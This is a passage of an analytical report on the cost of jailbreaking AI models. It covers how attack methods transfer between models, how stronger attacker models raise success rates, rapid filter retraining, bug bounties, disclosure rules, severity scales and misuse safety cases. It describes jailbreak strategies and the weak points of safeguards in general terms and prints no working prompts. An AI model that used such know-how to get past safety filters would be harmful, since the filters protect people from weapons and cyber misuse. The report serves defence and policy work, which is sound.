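FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 for about $58 each, largely because others had already invented and published the techniques. Attackers also teach one another. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that chatbots will help them fix weapons and plan attacks. A group that trains its members this way needs only a few people who can find jailbreaks themselves.

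Someone who discovers an attack method can also try it on other vendors' models. In the NIST release about his proof, Vassilev says that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it in another system soon afterwards.

With language models, general attack strategies seem to transfer between models better than exact wording does. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, note that some strategies invented by people, such as spreading a request over several messages, work on many models. Attack programs trained against one model often do poorly on newer ones. The character strings that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised on a small model worked on only 15 percent of requests to a larger one.

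### Better models make better attackers

Many jailbreak programs use one language model to attack another, and their owners can improve them just by switching to a more capable attacking model.

Panfilov and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They fine-tuned 22 models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals, then used them to attack 29 targets in more than 600 pairings. The attacking models used four programs, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The success rate S is the share of requests on which the best program got a harmful answer.

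The team measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the capability gap is

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

and the typical curve across the targets is

ln(S / (1 − S)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

The table applies this curve to some example scores.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
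|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 9% |
| 62% | 70% | 20% |
| 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 89.8% (a person) | 85% | 49% |
| 89.8% (a person) | 95% | 11% |

The target is the same in the first three rows, but the strongest attacker succeeds more than five times as often as the weakest. The best attacker in the experiment scored 62 percent, so the third row, which describes a stronger one, is extrapolated from the curve. Panfilov and colleagues advise vendors to retest their existing systems whenever somebody releases a much more capable open model.

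Attackers can also save money by using a weaker model to judge the replies. With 25 attempts, attacks succeeded about as often with a weak judge as with a strong one. The attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and mathematics. The team suspects that persuasion matters, though the correlation doesn't prove it.

The last two rows give a human attacker a fixed score of 89.8 percent, as the team did in its forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. The forecast probably underestimates people, who learn from each success and can use a language model as an assistant. UK AISI's specialists still found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch.

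Capability alone does not make a model safe. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their capability scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, although Llama 2 also refused some harmless requests. UK AISI found only a weak link between capability and robustness, but Panfilov and colleagues found a strong one after excluding those four models. They tested models ranging from one with 1 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3 and gave them all the same safety instructions. Both choices would make a trend easier to see.

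The contest held by Nasr and colleagues showed that people still find attacks that programs miss. But a program is much cheaper to use a second time. If someone published a program like UK AISI's Boundary Point search, other attackers would skip the months of development and pay only for the queries and for accounts that last through the search.

### How long an attack stays useful

Suppose a jailbreak costs 2,000 dollars to find and then earns its discoverer 100 dollars a day after expenses. If it works for T days, the profit is

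100T − 2,000

The attacker breaks even if the vendor patches the jailbreak after 20 days, and loses money if the patch comes sooner. The 20 days start when the attacker first uses the jailbreak, so a vendor that takes 15 days to notice it has only five left to patch it.

| Change to the example | Patch needed within |
|---|---|
| None | 20 days |
| The gain rises to 400 dollars a day | 5 days |
| A program cuts the discovery cost to 200 dollars | 2 days |
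| The attacker copies the method from a forum | No patch is fast enough |

A vendor has to patch faster as automated attacks improve. A patch stops someone who copied an attack method from earning more from it, but cannot make them lose money.

How much the patch covers matters as much as its speed. Suppose the attacker can get around it by rewording the prompt, for 300 dollars. The attacker recovers that in three days of use, so if the vendor takes five days over every patch, the attacker gains 200 dollars each time. If the patch also blocks the reworded versions, the attacker may have to spend about the original 2,000 dollars on a new method.

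### The repair cycle

To repair a safeguard, a vendor typically goes through these steps:

1. Find the attack, through its own testers, outside researchers or signs of misuse in its logs.
2. Reproduce it, and check whether the answers contain anything dangerous.
3. Generate variants by changing the wording, the language and the subject of the request.
4. Retrain the filter on the original attack and the variants, together with harmless requests.
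5. Attack the new filter with old methods and with variants that it has not seen.
6. Measure how many more honest requests it blocks, and adjust it if there are too many.

Anthropic went through much of this with Claude Fable 5. It said that more than 1,000 hours of testing before the release had produced no universal jailbreak (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026), but Amazon's researchers found a narrower way past the safeguards within days. The US government lifted its export controls on the model on June 30, after 19 days (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026). Anthropic brought the model back the next day with a new classifier. It says that government researchers tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong".

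The technical work probably took less than 19 days, because that period includes dealings with the government. The case was also unusual because vendors normally keep a model online while they prepare a patch, which gives attackers more time to exploit the vulnerability.

Making a filter more precise can take longer than patching the attack. In its post on Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic says that reducing both false alarms and missed attacks takes repeated adjustment. Starting with a very broad filter let people use the model in the meantime. A vendor that needs to respond quickly to an attack can also start with a broad filter, but honest users then face extra refusals until the vendor has a more precise one.

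### Blocking a family of attacks from one example

A vendor that has seen only one example of an attack can use a language model to write more. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response*, using six kinds of jailbreak against GPT-4o and two smaller models. A separate filter, Llama Guard 2, checked each prompt before the model received it. For each kind of jailbreak, they took one successful example and had a language model write 1,000 imitations aimed at various harmful requests. They then retrained the filter on the imitations and harmless prompts.

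The retrained filter cut the average success rate of the same kinds of attack by 99.6 percent, a factor of more than 240. The team also tested altered versions of each attack that the filter had not trained on, for example by using a different code to disguise the request. The success rate of these altered attacks fell by 93.6 percent, a factor of more than 15.

For an attack that used to work half the time, those factors would raise the average number of attempts per success from 2 to about 480 for the original attack and about 30 for the altered version. Thirty attempts cost very little in query fees, so the defence against altered versions depends heavily on the vendor noticing the failures and closing the account.

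Much of the retrained filter's improvement came from the imitations. Counting original and altered attacks together, it let through about 12 percent without imitations and about 1.3 percent with 1,000 imitations of each example. A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns for the system to block, also cut the original attacks by a factor of more than 15 but did much worse on the altered ones.

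Peng and colleagues report that the retrained filter refused hardly any more harmless prompts than the original had. They may slightly understate the increase, because the harmless prompts used in training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. The security test was also limited, because the team fixed the altered attacks in advance and no attacker studied the new filter to search for its weaknesses. They acknowledge that attackers who know the method may be able to design attacks around it.

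*DARWIN* (2026) continuously retrains a filter against an attack program that keeps developing new strategies. The filter caught an average of 95.0 percent of unsafe material on nine standard tests, more than any other filter in the comparison. A determined attacker would still search for the kind of unsafe material it misses most often.

### Bounties as evidence of attack cost

Vendors can also pay outsiders to report attacks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. In earlier rounds, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 and then $25,000. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 in July 2026 and made the scheme permanent. Both companies choose the participants and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

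OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems. It excludes jailbreaks but covers prompt injections that hijack an assistant at least half the time (Help Net Security, *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, 2026). OpenAI now pays much more for conventional security flaws, up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

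A 50,000-dollar reward for a jailbreak may go unclaimed even if finding one would cost less than 50,000 dollars. For example, a specialist who values an hour of work at 100 dollars and sees a 10 percent chance of winning has an expected reward of 5,000 dollars, so it makes sense to stop after 50 hours. An unclaimed reward may therefore mean only that several people gave up after a week or so.

Bounty hunters may also work for much less than their time is worth. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* quotes Anthropic's estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours testing its prototype filters, for a reward of up to 15,000 dollars. One reward of that size would come to less than 5 dollars per hour of everyone's work. Many participants presumably took part out of curiosity or for the reputation.

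A vendor sets the reward partly by how much harm a jailbreak could do, so a higher reward does not prove that the model has become harder to attack. Anthropic also gives participants free access to a copy of the model for testing, so unlike criminals, they don't have to pay query fees or replace banned accounts. Some skilled people never apply because they object to the non-disclosure agreement, so the results don't reflect their ability to break the model.

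A claimed reward is better evidence, because it shows at least one person found an attack under those conditions. To let readers estimate the effort an attack takes, the vendor would have to publish the hours the winner spent and the number of people who tried.

### Reporting a jailbreak

A vendor can patch an attack sooner if the person who finds it has somewhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that researchers often have nowhere to report what they find. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers, so he has both experience of the subject and a stake in it.

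They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Google says that problems such as jailbreaks take "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" to fix, and that users should report them through the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found that they could complain about a particular answer but could not describe a method. They counter that a vendor can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this claim for known families of attack, but not for attacks designed to evade the new filter. Even if a complete fix takes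 years, a vendor loses little by accepting reports.

Their second complaint is about the non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's biology programme forbids participants to reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts and findings. If the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model, the finder may not be free to warn the competitor, which leaves that model vulnerable.

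Secrecy is useful because publishing a working method cuts F to almost nothing for everyone else. Even after a patch, the method may work on models that nobody can update. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want the agreements to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also allow reports to governments and other affected vendors. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a general description helps attackers much less than a working prompt.

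Critics also object that vendors grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, even though admitting to a serious jailbreak damages a vendor's reputation. They propose an independent organisation that would grade reports, warn every affected vendor and publish how long each one takes to fix a problem. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated fixes for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the centre.

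Anthropic has already met some of these demands for cyber misuse. After the suspension of Fable 5, it opened a programme that anyone can use without a non-disclosure agreement, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it pays nothing. It also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity scale that runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into a tool, and how easily others could discover them. The first two criteria affect what an attacker gains, and the last two affect how much skill and searching an attack takes.

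From January 2027, Anthropic will give vendors of ordinary software 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it makes the flaws public (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* explains that the old deadline assumed nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, whereas when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it. The policy does not cover jailbreaks, but the reasoning probably applies to them too, since attackers can search for jailbreaks automatically.

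### When patching fails

A vendor cannot patch an attack it does not know about. An intelligence service might use a jailbreak only a few times a month, through accounts that otherwise look normal, and never share it. Peng and colleagues assume that the vendor can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, but it may not be able to when the attacker is this careful. The vendor's best chance is that somebody else finds the same method and reports it, or that an unrelated update happens to block it.

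Patching also comes too late if a single success does enormous harm. If one answer gives a group the last step it needs to make a biological weapon, the group still has that answer even if the vendor fixes the hole within an hour. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response works better when each success does little harm, or when the attacker needs a long series of exchanges. A weapons project that needs detailed answers over several months would give the vendor more chances to interrupt it.

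Patching an open-weight model does not fix copies that people have already downloaded, so an attacker whose jailbreak stops working on a closed model can try it on one of those copies.

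## Deciding how much attack cost is enough

An attack cost that stops a prankster may not stop an intelligence service. A developer therefore has to decide which attackers it needs to stop before it can decide how high the cost should be. It can then work out what protection it needs.

### Starting from the attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), takes this approach to the theft of a model's parameters. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost 78 million dollars, but a thief with the parameters could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, with no filters or account bans.

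RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes by the resources behind them, including money, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access to the target. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. The third class includes attackers as varied as hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. The fifth consists of top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies.

Five security levels match the five classes, so a system at Security Level 3 should withstand attackers of the third class. To work out what each level requires, RAND listed 38 ways to steal parameters, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then used interviews with 32 experts to rate how feasible each method is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A protection against a method belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. Eight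 methods are probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for the fourth or fifth, so a company that only needs Level 3 doesn't need protections against them.

The ratings describe a single operation against an ordinary technology company. A company that expects many attempts needs more protection than one rating suggests. For example, if each operation has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeds is 64 percent.

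RAND also warns against putting a single price on an attack by a state. Buying or developing a way to run code through a flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000, but a state agency that already has one has paid that one-time cost (F in the profit formula) and can use it again for very little.

The experts agreed much less about the fourth and fifth classes than about the first three, partly because most operations by well-resourced states never become public. The highest levels are therefore based on the least evidence.

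Developers have mostly not adopted a common scale for their safeguards. They describe their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with its predecessor, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Many publish frameworks that set out how much protection a model should have based on its dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored these frameworks against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18 percent, and a framework that combined the best score on every criterion would have reached 54 percent. In an essay for IFP, a US think tank, people who worked on RAND's security levels call for a national effort to reach Security Level 5, which suggests they do not think the industry has reached it.

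RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scheme to the know-how behind a model, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. It describes the protection needed against a given class of attacker, but does not specify which class a company should stop.

### An argument that the safeguards are good enough

Once a developer has decided which attackers to defend against, it can use a safety case to show that its safeguards stop enough of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a UK Ministry of Defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. If the model has that ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards stop attackers from using it.

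*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument of the second kind for an imaginary developer. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 each who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that its assistant adds less than a threshold T to the harm expected each year.

It builds the argument as follows:

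1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. Paid red-teamers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many answers each person has obtained after each amount of time.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the developer adds this time for every ban the red-teamers would have incurred.
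4. Experts estimate how many novices make an attempt each year, how long they would persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success would do.
5. The developer combines these figures to estimate the harm that remains with the safeguards in place.

The expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. p(t) is the chance that a novice succeeds after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The developer calculates R with and without the assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

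Safeguards enter the calculation by making the same progress take longer:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

The subscripts show whether the assistant has safeguards. A novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests, and E(r) is the extra time the novice spends getting around the safeguards.

Suppose ten novices a year attempt an attack that takes 60 requests, at two requests a day. Only those who finish can succeed, and one in ten of them does. The safeguards add one day per request. All the figures in the table are invented.

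| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 5% | 0.05 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.38 successes a year, and the protected one adds 0.03. If each success does $1 billion of damage, the safeguards cut the added harm from $380 million to $30 million a year.

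The developer can also work backwards from the harm it will accept to a design target. If it will accept at most 10 million dollars of added harm, expected successes must not exceed 0.03 a year, so at most 3 percent of novices can persist to the end. If 3 percent would persist for 110 days, the safeguards have to add 80 days, which means 32 hours per request instead of 24. Safeguards that added 90 days would cancel all the time the assistant saves.

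A universal jailbreak would change this calculation, because an attacker could find it once and use it for all 60 requests. UK AISI's specialists needed about seven hours to find one for the better-protected system in their comparison. If a novice took seven hours, the project would take little more than 30 days and nearly all the risk would return. The imaginary developer therefore retrains its filters every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found. During testing, it also retrains them after every three answered requests, so the red-teamers have to keep finding new methods.

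Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that appears suddenly and that the developer cannot fix. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to complete their projects. The developer in the example promises to respond within one month, by restricting access if necessary, so it would act in time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month limit is arbitrary, and their simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak does not attract more attackers. If the news doubled the number of attempts, the harm would double too and the developer would have less time.

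### From paid testers to real attackers

The weakest step in the argument is inferring how well real attackers will do from how well paid testers do. Clymer and colleagues support this inference by having the developer hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them well for success, exclude anyone with a financial stake in the company, and give them at least the resources and information a novice would have. With these precautions, the average tester is likely to be better than the average novice. But the developer also has to worry about the luckiest of thousands of outsiders, who may publish what they find.

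For example, suppose each of ten testers has a 10 percent chance of finding a particular universal jailbreak in a month. Outside the company, 10,000 users experiment with the model, and each has a 0.1 percent chance. Together, the testers have a 65 percent chance of finding the jailbreak, while the users are almost certain to.

Under the safety case, the developer partly deals with this by continuing the tests after release. The red team searches social media and black markets for new methods, and the developer buys jailbreaks whose price falls to what a novice might pay. However, a group that trains its own members in jailbreaking has no reason to post or sell its methods. The testers may also lack the subject knowledge to break a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. The example excludes experts by assuming that only novices need the assistant's help, but someone who has completed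 half a biology degree may be neither a novice nor an expert.

The estimates of attempts, damage and persistence are hardly more certain, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model. A developer can enter pessimistic values for those, but it may then restrict a model that was safe enough. A pessimistic value for the testers' hours is harder to choose. If a real attacker needed only a fifth of the testers' time in the example, the safeguards would add 12 days instead of 60, and the project would take 42 days. Perhaps a third of the novices would persist that long. Nobody has published data showing whether a factor of five is too cautious or not cautious enough. Developers could start to collect it by checking how long banned users had been trying before they first succeeded.

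### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The safety case assumes that a developer decides when the risk is too high and has a month to respond. In June 2026, the US government made that decision for Anthropic with an order that took effect immediately.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The government then learned that the Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June it placed both models under export controls.

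The controls covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. According to the law firm Steptoe, US law treats giving a foreign national access to a controlled product within the country as an export to that person's home country, which generally requires a licence. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

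Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. An attacker with a stolen American identity might pass such a check, while many honest foreign customers would not.

Anthropic called the jailbreak minor because weaker models could find the same flaws, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so the same method might also have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Steptoe's account of the officials' technical concern also comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small.

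### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no common scale for judging the Amazon report. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

The draft adds up a jailbreak's scores on four criteria: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. A jailbreak scores lower on ease of weaponisation if an attacker needs skill and many retries to turn it into an attack. It scores lower on discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted person has found it and kept it secret.

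If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level, which the people judging the jailbreak may raise but not lower. They might raise it when a fix will take a long time, or when a narrow method reveals a single devastating flaw.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell then would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

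The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since drafted a similar framework for use across companies. Kumari's *Explained* reported on 9 November 2026 that the Forum had released Version 1.0 and would take comments until 21 December. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, adds that the Forum advises against relying on the draft in the meantime.

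The framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four factors. Capability gain and capability scope measure its severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely attackers are to use it. The combined scores produce a rating from low to critical.

A hypothetical jailbreak makes a model attack one brand of office router as skilfully as it would without safeguards, but doesn't work for anything else. A novice can paste in the prompt and let the model do the rest, but the specialist who found it needed a privileged testing account and 40,000 dollars in fees.

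| Factor | What scores 0 | What scores 3 | This jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools | Abilities like those of a model without safeguards | 3 |
| Capability scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign | 0 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort | 3 |
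| Ease of discovery | Great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up | 0 |

The scores add up to 6 out of 12. If someone posts the prompt online, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 9, although the model has not changed. If a free model can later attack the same router equally well, the capability gain falls to 0 and the jailbreak drops to the bottom of the scale, because the Forum uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest.

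That last change helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it can make the danger look smaller than it is. The router's owners are worse off when a free model can attack it, even though the jailbreak now gets a lower rating. The Forum says that a jailbreak rated zero still needs attention through ordinary security practice.

Ease of discovery is also a poor measure of the risk from someone who already has the method. If an intelligence service found the router jailbreak, the jailbreak would score 0 on discovery because others would struggle to find it, but the service could use it the same day. A public scale partly answers Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that vendors grade reports by rules outsiders cannot see. But the vendor may still choose the scores, and both drafts cover only cyber misuse.

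### The value of delay

A developer may not need safeguards that last forever. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know a dangerous ability exists but most attackers cannot yet use it. During that time, people can put the ability to good use, governments can improve their rules, and likely victims can prepare.

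The institute does not expect the buffer to last, because the cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly. Somebody will eventually release one without good safeguards. The institute's report, citing outside data, put the gap between closed and open models at four to eight months in 2025. If that gap still holds, safeguards that would resist attack for three years provide only four to eight months of protection for an ability that open models will soon have. The buffer ends when attackers beat the safeguards or when a comparable unprotected model appears, whichever comes first.

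Delaying attackers by even a few months can prevent a lot of harm. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use, and technicians can repair 200 hospitals a month. All 1,000 are exposed if criminals get the ability immediately, but only 200 are still exposed if safeguards delay them by four months.

This benefit depends on whether defenders can repair flaws during the buffer. If nobody repairs anything for four months, the safeguards have only postponed the attacks. Defenders need to know about a flaw to repair it, which may mean giving them the same model that the safeguards keep from everyone else. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to selected partners follows this logic, but a small hospital's software supplier is unlikely to be among them.

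The argument also works much better for software than for biology. A supplier can write and distribute a patch within weeks, whereas a new vaccine usually takes far longer to develop, test and manufacture. An eight-month buffer might be enough to improve disease surveillance or stockpile masks, but probably not to protect a population against a new pathogen.

### When one success is too many

For most crimes, a developer can accept that some attacks will succeed. Halving the number of fraudulent invoices is worthwhile even if thousands still get through. Cutting the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic from 10 to 1 percent would be a far greater achievement, but the chance of at least one over ten years would still be almost 10 percent.

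Clymer and colleagues' threshold can reflect this in principle. When D is enormous, the chance of success has to be tiny for expected harm to stay below T. But testing cannot confirm such a small chance. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30,000 failed attempts to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 succeeds. If each test lasted two weeks, like the shortest attempt in their safety case, the testers would need more than 1,100 years of combined working time. The developer would have to rely on experts' judgment for most of the argument.

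The monthly response doesn't help either if an attacker needs only a few answers or can do the damage within days. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of safety case is hard to make for such threats, and they leave the fast-moving ones as an open problem.

A developer facing this kind of harm should therefore not rely mainly on attack cost for protection. It can leave the dangerous knowledge out of the public model, or give the capability only to vetted people while others build defences against it. Strong safeguards are still worth having on whatever it releases, since they reduce the number of people who can try. But a case for release that depends on nobody ever finding a universal jailbreak has little support, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that its testers had found one in every system they had examined.
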